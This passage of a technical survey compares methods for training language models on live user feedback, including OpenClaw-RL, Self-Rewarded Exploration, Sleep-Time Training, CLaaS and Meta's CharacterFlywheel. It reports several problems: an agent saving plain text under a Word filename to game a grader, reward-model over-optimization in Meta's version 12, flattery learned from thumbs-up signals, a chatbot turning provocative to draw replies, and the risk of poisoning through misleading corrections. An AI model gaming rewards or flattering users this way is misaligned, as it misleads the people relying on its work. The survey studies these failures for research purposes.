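The judge can write several hints for one correction, and the first version of OpenClaw-RL used the longest. The revised version generates three hints and, for each one, compares the teacher's four most likely tokens with the student's at every position. It then uses the hint for which the two share the most tokens.

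This is because the loss covers only tokens that the student already considers likely. If a hint tells the model to answer in Spanish, for example, the student's four most likely tokens might all be English words, each with a low probability under the teacher. Training would make all four less likely without making any Spanish word a specific target. The teacher would also have to score the rest of an English reply that it would never have generated. Wang and colleagues attribute instability in this kind of training to such mismatches between teacher and student. Choosing hints for overlap reduces the problem but favors those that ask for small changes.

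### Experiments with simulated users

In the first experiment, a language model played a student who wanted help with grade-school math homework but didn't want the answers to look AI-written. The assistant ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The language model that played the student also scored how well the assistant's first answer to each problem suited the student's taste. The average score before training was 0.17.

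| Training signal | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Votes and hints | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Votes alone achieved little. Hints worked much better but took longer, because only some replies contain a correction. The combination's early lead is surprisingly large given how little either signal achieved alone after eight updates, and the results have no error bars. The final scores are therefore better evidence than the speed of improvement.

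The revised experiments had three simulated users, all played by Qwen3-32B. A student wanted clear step-by-step explanations, a teaching assistant wanted detailed comments on homework, and a teacher wanted friendly, patient comments. The assistant needed an average of 10.3 sessions to match a user's preference when all three trained it together, and 15.0 when each trained it separately. Joint training was probably faster because three users fill a batch of 16 examples sooner than one does.

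These simulated users were much easier to learn from than real people. Each had a fixed preference and instructions to ask for a rewrite whenever a result fell short. Real users change their minds, put up with small annoyances and often don't explain what they dislike. The simulated users also complained in only one direction. The teacher, for example, could ask for friendlier comments but had no instruction to object when they became too friendly. Before training, the assistant's comment on one correct solution was "Correct answer: 189 hours." Afterward, it wrote several paragraphs of praise with five emoji and complimented the student for not dividing by four when the problem didn't call for it.

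The simulations also left out users with bad intentions. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison the model, and that a model trained on one person's conversations may contain private information that attackers want. A bad correction to a personal model mainly harms the person who gave it, but in a shared model it would affect everyone who uses it.

An assistant can also adapt without training, by storing notes about its user and reading them before later tasks. Mem0 and Cognee, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison, work this way. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, found little difference between using notes and training with OpenClaw-RL's votes. With a 4-billion-parameter model, OpenClaw-RL scored 21.8 out of 100, and two memory methods, ReasoningBank and MemEvolve, scored 20.9 and 20.6. With a 30-billion-parameter model,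 OpenClaw-RL scored slightly lower than both. The test left out hints, the part of OpenClaw-RL that had worked best in its developers' experiments.

### The single-attempt problem

GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, gives attempt *i* the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73, and each failure has −0.58.

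A live task allows only one attempt, so the mean reward r̄ equals r and the advantage is always zero. Neither praise nor complaints would therefore change the model.

OpenClaw-RL avoids this by using the vote itself as the advantage. With on-policy data, the resulting update is correct on average but noisy. If the user approves of 90% of replies, nine out of ten updates reinforce whatever the model wrote, and the few complaints have to cancel the excess reinforcement. Using the vote this way also makes old data more harmful, as in the earlier worked example.

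Developers can reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward. The baseline can be the average reward on other tasks, as in the REINFORCE++ algorithm, or the reward predicted by a separately trained model. But a baseline can't provide an example of a better attempt. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the exploration bottleneck. If the assistant delivers a poor report, the user's reaction may identify its faults, but the training data still contains no good report.

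### More attempts in saved copies

Tan and colleagues built DEAL, a testbed in which an agent works through a long series of related tasks and gets one attempt at each. One series has 1,800 AI research tasks, such as checking a paper's claims against its code, and the other has 2,000 office tasks. After each attempt, a language model playing the user gives a score and a comment based on a hidden list of criteria.

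Their training method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, saves a copy of the files before the agent starts. After the user reacts, the current model makes seven more attempts without seeing the feedback. Each attempt runs in a separate copy of the files, and the user never sees any of them. A frozen copy of the original model uses the feedback and the live attempt to write a scoring guide, then scores the seven attempts so that GRPO can compare them as a group.

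The frozen model tends to score too generously, but this does little harm within the group. If every score is too high by the same amount, so is the mean, and each score's difference from the mean stays the same. Mixing in the user's score for the live attempt would stop the error from canceling. Suppose the live attempt deserves 0.6 and the others average 0.4, but the frozen model adds 0.3 to each of the others. They then average 0.7, and the live attempt looks worse than average. In a sample of 100 tasks, mixing the scores gave a negative advantage to 29 of the 54 live attempts that were clearly better than average. Tan and colleagues therefore leave the live attempt out of the group.

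Errors that differ between attempts don't cancel. If each score is off by at most ε after removing the shared bias, the attempt with the highest score can be up to 2ε worse than the best one, since the best attempt's score may be ε too low and the other's ε too high. So picking the top-scoring attempt beats making a single attempt if the extra attempts raise the expected quality of the best attempt by more than 2ε.

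In the same sample, an average attempt earned 30 points out of 100 by the hidden criteria, and the best of seven earned 60. The attempt that the frozen model ranked first earned 50 when the scoring guide used the user's feedback and 44 when it didn't. The self-scores could therefore pick out attempts much better than the average, and the feedback made them more accurate.

The table shows results for Gemma4-E4B, a small open model. "Gain" is the average improvement over the original model during the series, and "new tasks" is the score on 200 unseen tasks afterward.

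| Method | Research gain | Research, new tasks | Office gain | Office, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill (writes reusable skills) | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE (retrieves past successes) | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ (trains on the live attempt) | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

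Training on live attempts alone beat the memory and skill methods on research tasks but did slightly worse than CASCADE on office tasks. The extra attempts helped on both kinds of task. They increased total training time by only a third, from 18 to 24 hours for the research tasks, because the agent made them while other parts of the system were updating the model.

Much of the improvement didn't depend on user feedback. After about 300 research tasks, the model scored 32.6 on new tasks, up from 21.3. When the frozen model wrote its scoring guides from the task descriptions alone, the score after 320 tasks was 28.2, so roughly seven of the eleven points came without feedback. The model scored 29.0 when 80% of the comments were deliberately misleading, which suggests the method is robust to bad feedback, but those comments came with accurate scores. A malicious or confused user would probably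 get both wrong.

DEAL also produced a clear case of reward hacking. When a task asked for a Word document, the agent sometimes saved plain text under a Word filename. The simulated user judged the text and gave partial credit, although a real user couldn't have opened the file properly. The model exploited this more and more, and in one REINFORCE++ run the training reward collapsed after about 40 updates. Tan and colleagues fixed it with a program that gives any invalid file a score of zero.

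Saved copies work for tasks that involve only files. They can't reproduce a person, so repeating a conversation would require a simulated user, which would bring back the errors that Cursor wanted to avoid by training on live use. Restoring a copy also can't undo an email or a purchase, so the agent would need a simulated version of any outside service it uses.

### Repairing failed attempts overnight

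Extra attempts don't help if they all fail, because every advantage is then zero. Sleep-Time Training uses a stronger model to correct the failures while the user is away. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6-Luna as the stronger model and assistants with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

Each night's training has two stages. In the first, the stronger model rewrites the day's attempts as complete, corrected demonstrations. The system runs the corrected actions in a fresh copy of the environment to check that they work, and the assistant learns to imitate the demonstrations that pass.

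In the second stage, the assistant makes new attempts, and the stronger model finds the earliest mistake in each and replaces only that action. The assistant then continues from there. If it makes another mistake, the process repeats until the attempt passes or reaches a limit. GRPO then compares the original and repaired attempts. If the original fails and the repaired one succeeds, their rewards are 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are −1 and +1. The assistant can therefore learn from a task it has never solved on its own.

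This makes the data off-policy. Suppose the stronger model had a 50% chance of writing a particular correction, and the assistant would have written it 0.1% of the time. The correct importance weight is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. But the formula in Liu and colleagues divides by the assistant's earlier probability instead of the stronger model's, so the weight starts at 1, as though the assistant had written the correction. Training on that step is therefore closer to imitation than to the policy gradient.

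The test followed one simulated user through four days of tasks, and the assistant was trained after each of the first three days. The score was the product of measures of task completion, efficiency and adherence to the user's preferences. With the 4-billion-parameter assistant, Sleep-Time Training scored 40.8, almost twice OpenClaw-RL's 21.8. Both stages were necessary to reach that score, since imitation alone scored 24.3 and reinforcement learning alone scored 23.7. The advantage was smaller for larger assistants. With 9 billion parameters, Sleep-Time Training scored 41.0 and OpenClaw-RL scored 31.6.

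The comparison gives Sleep-Time Training two advantages. It left out OpenClaw-RL's hints, and only Sleep-Time Training learned from demonstrations by GPT-5.6-Luna, which the other methods used just to judge attempts or manage notes. Some of the gain probably comes from imitating a better model, and a company already serving its best model couldn't get that part.

When the request no longer mentioned any of the user's preferences, the assistant's score fell only from 40.8 to 39.3. Liu and colleagues also conclude from this that the assistant had learned those preferences. But the other methods' scores barely changed either, and ReasoningBank's rose from 20.9 to 23.5, so the small drop may mean only that the mentions weren't very useful.

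Training the smallest assistant took about 12 GPU-hours a night, or an hour and a half on eight GPUs. This fits easily into a night, but it is a lot of computing for one user with 20 tasks a day.

### Reusing attempts from a replay buffer

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) gets more from each live attempt by training on it repeatedly. The system keeps up to 512 recent attempts in a *replay buffer* and draws 32 at random for each update. It applies importance weights and deletes attempts once they reach a maximum age.

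The test used 100 scenarios in which an attacking model tried to make Qwen3-8B break the rules in its instructions. The attacker had three tries per scenario and adapted to the results, and a program checked whether Qwen3-8B had followed the rules. Without further training, Qwen3-8B resisted 27.2% of attacks.

Fallah and colleagues compared REINFORCE++ with SDPO, a *self-distillation* method in which a slowly changing copy of the model receives the feedback and acts as the teacher. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the final model resisted across all 100 scenarios.

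| Maximum age of an attempt, in updates | REINFORCE++ | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 35.8 | 52.1 |
| 25 | 43.9 | 68.4 |
| 50 | collapsed | 75.2 |

Reusing data helped both methods, but REINFORCE++ failed when the data became too old. This age limit is far below the 1,024 updates that Mu-GRPO handled with groups of answers to math problems, though it still allows a lot of reuse in a loop as slow as Composer's.

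Self-distillation probably works better with older data because the teacher's feedback depends less on which version of the model wrote the text. A reward measures only how good an old reply was, while the teacher also identifies which tokens would have been better. The expert's labels in DAgger remain useful for a similar reason. Fallah and colleagues emphasize that the teacher changes slowly, which gives the student a steadier target.

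By the end, the model had trained on all 100 scenarios, so its performance on scenarios it hadn't yet reached is a fairer test. It resisted 61.2% of the attacks in those scenarios with self-distillation and 37.0% with REINFORCE++. With the feedback kept in the prompt instead of used for training, it resisted 28.3%, about the same as with no adaptation.

Tan and colleagues got the opposite result in DEAL, where self-distillation on the same seven attempts did worse than scoring each attempt as a whole. This may be because the tasks differ in length. The feedback in CLaaS concerns one reply, so the teacher can use it to judge individual words, whereas the feedback in DEAL concerns the result of a long series of actions. A comment that a spreadsheet lacks a column gives the teacher little information about most of the tokens that produced the spreadsheet.

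### Extracting lessons from logs

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses no rewards. The method assumes that the company has logs of its model at work but can't access the user's computer to repeat a task. The model reads the logs one by one and adds general lessons to a list.

A frozen copy of the model then receives the list of lessons and becomes the teacher. The student gets part of a logged session, up to a point where the model had to respond, and writes a new response without seeing the list. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, using the same KL loss that Composer 2.5 uses with its hints. The company then releases the improved model, collects new logs and repeats the process.

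The current model generates the student's responses during training, so they are on-policy even though the logs are not. The logs supply only the situations, which come from the model version that users had at the start of the round. Each new response ends after one turn, so training doesn't require knowing how the user would have reacted, but the student also can't learn from the response's consequences.

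Dong and colleagues tested this on two small puzzle games without telling the models the rules. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of puzzles before training. It solved 7.8% after being trained to act as though its prompt contained raw logs, and 21.4% when extracted lessons replaced the logs. The raw logs apparently contained too much irrelevant detail.

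The second game, Frozen Lake, requires the player to cross a grid without falling into holes. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 7.3% of grids at first, 22.7% after training on lessons from a larger model, and 31.1% after training on its own lessons. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's lessons described strategies that the smaller one couldn't carry out. This is consistent with Sleep-Time Training's success with a stronger model, because there the assistant received complete demonstrations and then practiced continuing from its own actions.

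In an off-policy version, the teacher wrote the responses and the student imitated them. The student did worse at Frozen Lake than with on-policy training, and it became worse at following unrelated instructions. With on-policy responses, that ability stayed close to its original level. These results are a reason to prefer on-policy training even when the method has no policy gradient for off-policy data to bias.

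Puzzle games suit this approach because the rules are the same for every player, so a lesson from one log applies to all the others. But users' preferences differ, and a company that trained one person's preference for short explanations into a shared model would impose it on people who want longer ones. The method also has no reward with which to catch a false lesson, so a mistaken conclusion from the logs would go directly into the teacher's instructions.

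### Whose output each method trains on

| Method | Source of the text used in training | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | The live model | Nearly |
| Self-Rewarded Exploration | The current model, working in saved copies | Nearly |
| Sleep-Time Training | The assistant, with demonstrations and repairs by a stronger model | No |
| CLaaS | Versions up to 25 or 50 updates old | No, but importance weights partly correct for age |
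| Online Experiential Learning | The current model, responding to logged situations | Yes for responses, no for situations |

OpenClaw-RL clears its stored examples after every update, but the model keeps serving the user during training, so some replies come from the previous version. Self-Rewarded Exploration has a similar lag because it generates attempts and updates the model at the same time.

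Some methods can stay on-policy without releasing every update. Self-Rewarded Exploration and Online Experiential Learning generate their training text away from the user, so a developer could make many updates and test the result before releasing it. OpenClaw-RL needs the user's reaction to the current model's reply, and its training loop sends new weights to the user after every 16 examples without requiring them to pass a test first.

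## Meta's CharacterFlywheel: retraining the reward model over 15 model versions

Meta took a slower approach than OpenClaw-RL's with the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It retrained the reward model on live conversations, then trained the policy against it while users kept chatting with the old version. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, dated from March 2024 to March 2025. After the public launch in July 2024, a new version came out every three to six weeks, which left time for a week-long A/B test of each one.

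### Why reward models need new data

Anthropic tried a similar cycle in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Paid workers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The team trained a reward model on these choices and a policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model became less reliable at high scores, probably because its training data contained few very good replies. The team therefore had the workers chat with the new policy, which wrote better replies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks.

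Bai and colleagues trained two policies on the same number of comparisons to test whether the new data helped only by adding to the total. One policy used about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from a version that picked its best reply out of several, and 15,000 from the retrained policies. Workers clearly preferred the second policy. But better replies are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time for the original model's replies and only 67% for the retrained policies' replies.

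At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when nobody refreshes the reward model. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then trained policies to maximize the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which represents true quality, rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising. This is *over-optimization*. For reinforcement learning, true quality followed the formula

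R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. A larger α means faster improvement early on, and a larger β means that the reward model becomes misleading sooner.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3. True quality peaks at 3.1 when d is about 10, drops to 2.0 at d = 20, and is back at its starting level at d = 28. If the developer stops at d = 10 and trains a new reward model on the current policy's output, and the new one works as well as the first, the next 10 units add another 3.1, for a total of 6.2 instead of 2.0. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the distance d equally among k reward models adds βd log k to true quality. They assume that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up.

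*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds and found smaller gains. Over-optimization decreased with each round but never disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third. The best method trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from the original model every round. Continuing from the latest policy was much riskier, because training an over-optimized policy against a better reward model usually failed to repair it. Loops like Cursor's may face the same risk, since they keep updating the same weights.

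### One cycle at Meta

Meta's cycle starts with conversations between users and the current version. The company filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and adjusts the mix of the rest. For instance, at least 10% of the sample must come from the first turn of a conversation, and no character can supply more than 3%.

Annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and choose the more engaging of two replies. Some judge saved conversations, which Meta calls static chats. Others talk to the character themselves and judge its replies at every turn, which Meta calls interactive chats. Annotators also flag unnecessary refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. Meta filters the pairs of replies by differences in length and number of emojis, because otherwise the reward model might learn to judge replies by these features.

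Meta trains two reward models on the comparisons. One, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, scores a single reply and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The other compares two replies and predicts which one people would prefer. Meta uses this second model only for evaluation, as a second check on the policy, which hasn't trained directly against it.

The policy starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose Meta model, and goes through three stages of training:

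1. In *rejection sampling*, a model writes several replies to each recent prompt, and Meta keeps the one with the highest score if it passes a threshold. The policy learns to imitate these replies, along with other examples. Some come from a larger model with 405 billion parameters, which is too expensive to serve to users.
2. A short round of direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on ranked pairs without a reward model, makes urgent fixes to safety and style.
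3. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new replies to saved conversations, and the reward model scores them.

As in Online Experiential Learning, the replies in the third stage are on-policy but no user sees them, so Meta can make many updates between releases. Only the conversation histories and the reward model's training data depend on earlier versions.

Meta wanted difficult conversations for reinforcement learning, and at first it chose those in which the policy's replies had low average scores. But Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, and choosing by average score included four times too many role-playing and romantic chats. Meta switched to prompts where the scores of different replies varied most. This avoids the problem because adding a constant to all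 the scores for a prompt doesn't change their variance.

Before release, Meta runs standard benchmarks, safety tests and checks for problems such as preachy replies. It also calculates a *win rate*, the percentage of prompts for which a reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old version's. Meta then runs an A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on each version for seven days. The test measures *engagement breadth*, the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters, and *engagement depth*, the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who engage.

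Depth alone can be misleading, because a version can raise it by driving away casual users. Suppose 25 people send 40 messages each and another 25 send 4 each, for an average of 22. If ten of the casual users leave, the average rises 20% to 26.5, although nobody is sending more messages. Breadth would fall in this case, so reporting both makes sense.

### Reward models that age within a month

Nie and colleagues tested four reward models on four batches of comparisons. Each model had trained on all the data up to a certain date. Each cell of the table gives the model's accuracy on static chats, then on interactive chats. Guessing would score 0.5.

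| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.572 / 0.503 | 0.558 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.513 |
| October 18 | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | 0.557 / 0.510 | 0.555 / 0.521 |
| November 18 | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | 0.619 / 0.546 |
| December 29 | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

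The September model correctly judged 72.5% of the static chats in its own batch but only 57.2% of those in the October batch, from 25 days later. On interactive chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Training on the October data raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1% for static chats and 64.4% for interactive ones. The newer models also remained accurate on old batches, so Meta could keep adding data without losing what the models had learned from earlier comparisons.

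But the September model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one. If users' tastes or the policy's style had drifted steadily, its accuracy should have kept falling. Instead, it fell all at once, which suggests that each batch had its own peculiarities. Nie and colleagues likewise conclude that the batches captured fairly distinct preferences. The policy that wrote the replies had changed between batches, and so had the product, which gained image generation that autumn. Part of the drop could be an artifact. Every high score in the table is for a batch the model had trained on, so the size of the effect depends on how well Meta separated the test comparisons from the training ones.

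*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier family of models, notes that a reward model can quickly become less accurate on output from a new version of the model it scores. Meta therefore collected new comparisons from the latest version before each round of training.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more data from the old policy wouldn't solve the problem. A reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, so training finds the best approximation for the replies in its data. Suppose people prefer longer replies up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only learn a straight line relating length to reward. If the old policy wrote between 50 and 150 words, the best line slopes upward, however many comparisons the developer collects. When a new policy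 writes 300 words, the reward model then scores longer replies higher, even though people prefer shorter ones.

Their remedy reuses the old comparisons. They retrain the reward model with each comparison weighted by

w = π(y₊) π(y₋) / ( μ(y₊) μ(y₋) ),

where μ is the policy that wrote the two replies and π is the current one. The new reward model then fits best where the current policy writes. This improved the final policy on a summarization task and a chatbot task without any new labels. But weights can't provide information about replies that the old policy practically never wrote. If none of its replies exceeded 150 words, no weighting would reveal that people dislike 300. Meta's approach costs more because it pays annotators to judge new replies, but it doesn't have this limitation.

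A developer could also update the reward model much more often than Meta did. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a method that alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, using a simulator to choose between replies. Versions that updated the policy directly, without a reward model, did better than training on a fixed dataset but weren't competitive with the full method. With human annotators, the frequency of updates would be limited by how quickly they can supply labels.

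The labels are noisy. Meta had three annotators judge each pair in a set from user traffic and trained reward models on the results. When the test used one random annotator's choice per pair, training raised the single-reply model's accuracy by about one point at most, from 59.0% to 60.2%. On only the pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%. A developer who tests with single labels could therefore easily miss a real improvement or decline in a reward model.

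### Prompts from the latest version

The conversation histories used as prompts in reinforcement learning can be out of date, just as the reward model can. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint, one with prompts from the latest version's traffic and the other with prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained with the latest prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth.

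Both models generated their own replies during training, so the difference came from the conversation histories they were replying to. A history contains the character's earlier messages, written by whichever version was live at the time. Training on old histories is like teaching the model to continue conversations that another model began. DAgger addresses this problem.

The test doesn't separate the effect of a newer policy from the effect of newer traffic, though. Newer conversations also come from more recent users, who may want different things or use newer features. Nie and colleagues don't say how old the older prompts were, so we can't tell how quickly prompts lose their value. Meta got this benefit with a cycle of several weeks, so on-policy prompts don't require a release every few hours.

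Fresh histories also carry the current version's bad habits into the next one. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so using emojis couldn't directly earn a reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 updates. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had copied and amplified the style of earlier messages. Another possible explanation is that the reward model gave higher scores to the enthusiastic wording that usually comes with emojis. Meta now cleans the histories before training, for example by removing overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown". This and similar cleaning of the fine-tuning examples cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%.

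### The failure of version 12

The reward model rated replies from version 12 (November 2024) above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

The table lists the eight versions Meta tested after launch, ordered by win rate on user traffic. The win rates come from the reward model that scores single replies, and the engagement figures are changes measured in the A/B tests.

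| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |

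Nie and colleagues blame over-optimization, saying that reinforcement learning pushed the policy toward replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. The accuracy table supports this, since no reward model available for version 12 reached 62% accuracy on the static chats collected the following month, or 55% on the interactive ones. But the aging of the reward models can't alone explain version 12's failure, because those available for version 11 were no better on the next batch, and version 11 succeeded.

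Meta responded by setting a ceiling on a new version's win rate, which should stay below 65% and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit and that their success validates it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic. Versions 11 and 14 had the largest gains in breadth, and strict enforcement would have blocked both because they were above the ceiling.

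The table resembles Gao and colleagues' curve, since breadth tends to rise with the win rate up to 68% and then collapses. A ceiling on the win rate makes sense if the curve has such a peak, but one failure among eight versions can't show whether the peak is at 65% or 69%. The peak would also move whenever Meta retrained the reward model.

The gap between the win rates on user traffic and internal traffic seems to be a better warning sign. Internal traffic comes from people such as contractors and researchers who test the characters before and after release. A policy that has improved should do well with them too. Version 12 did 27 points worse on internal traffic than on user traffic, while the next largest gap was 11 points, for version 14. On internal traffic, the reward model preferred the old version to version 12. Meta could have seen this before any user tried version 12, and it now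 treats a large gap as suspicious.

The damage was limited. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in depth runs from −5.6% to −0.2%, so the true effect may have been close to zero, and the main loss was a month without progress. Developers who release a version every few hours would have far less time to notice such a failure.

Instead of limiting the win rate, a developer can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how this limit should depend on the amount of data. In their mathematical model, the quality of each possible reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, and a fraction p of all replies relevant to any given prompt, the expected gain in quality is at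 most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this bound, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. The logarithm grows slowly. If p is 1%, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 9.9, which increases the largest possible gain by only 14%. In experiments with a large reward model as the judge, a formula of this form explained at least 97% of the variation in results.

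This suggests that collecting more comparisons of the same kind quickly stops being worthwhile. However, the model treats replies as independent draws from a fixed pool, so it leaves out the main benefit of Meta's cycle, which is that a better policy writes better replies for annotators to compare.

### Why Meta kept user reactions out of reinforcement learning

Most of Meta's reward comes from the annotators' choices. Meta also has millions of reactions from real users, and it trained classifiers to predict them. One predicts whether the user will continue the conversation within ten minutes, and another whether the user will give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these two largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that make the classifiers unsafe to use directly as rewards.

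Users often don't react to a useful clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the classifier learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. Composer had the opposite problem and asked too many questions. In both cases, the reward measured the reaction to a single step, but the user cared about the whole exchange.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is likely to say "thank you" or "have a good night". The classifier learns to reward pleasantries and flattery, a problem Nie and colleagues compare to ChatGPT's sycophancy.

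The balance of positive and negative reactions also varies with the type of conversation. Suppose 4% of replies get a thumbs-up when people request images, but only 1% do in romantic role-play. A classifier can then predict reactions fairly well by recognizing the type of conversation, without learning what makes a reply good. A policy trained on its scores could get higher scores by steering people toward images.

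Finally, the classifiers rely too heavily on how satisfied the user already seemed. A happy user is more likely to give a thumbs-up whatever the character says next. Like the overgenerous scores in Self-Rewarded Exploration, this bias cancels out when training compares several replies to the same prompt. But a classifier that relies mostly on the user's mood provides little information about which reply is best, so the remaining differences in score may be mostly noise.

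Meta therefore uses these two classifiers only as additional scores in rejection sampling. Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of version 12 as a reason for this, so Meta may have trained that version directly on user reactions, though they don't say so.

Rejection sampling is safer because it limits how far the policy can move. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence from choosing the best of n replies as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 replies and only 3.6 for 100. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so the policy can drift much further toward replies that the classifier scores too highly.

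A small push can still do harm. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained classifiers on 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, and on what users did next. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible replies each time and sent the one a classifier scored highest. The table compares some of these classifiers. The lead is the percentage of comparisons in which human judges preferred the new reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the original chatbot's.

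| What the classifier predicts | Lead with human judges | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing messages that would get a reply made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, and people didn't like it any better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked users into replying. Meta's prediction that the user will continue the conversation is almost the same signal. Choosing messages by whether the user would sound joyful worked much better. It improved the chatbot's messages and halved the share that were controversial. But Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious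 subjects, because people rarely sound joyful when they discuss injustice or a bad day.

### Lost math and coding ability

Training for conversation made the model worse at other tasks. The table compares Llama 3.1 70B with version 7, which Meta finished a week before the public launch, and version 14, from February 2025. MATH contains competition math problems, GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, MBPP and HumanEval test whether a model can write short Python programs, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

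| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 92.3 | 93.6 |
| MBPP | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| HumanEval | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| MMLU | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

The large losses on MATH and MBPP happened before launch, so training on public traffic didn't cause them. The earliest versions were even worse at math, with version 2 scoring 35.4 on MATH. Later versions gradually recovered some of the ability that Meta's first rounds of fine-tuning had removed.

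The exception is MBPP, where the score rose to 70.0 in version 8, the first after launch, and then fell to 55.8 by version 14. Both versions scored 76.2 on HumanEval, which tests similar skills, so the drop may reflect a change in something like answer formatting more than a loss of programming ability. People who chat with fictional characters seldom need Python, so the A/B tests wouldn't have revealed the drop.

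*Llama 2* reports a similar problem from an earlier Meta project. The model's third version was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions because Meta had trained it only on samples from the second. Adding the best samples from all previous versions fixed this. Meta took a related precaution with the characters by mixing Llama 3.1's original training data into each round, which may explain why most scores held up.

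### Is engagement a sound target?

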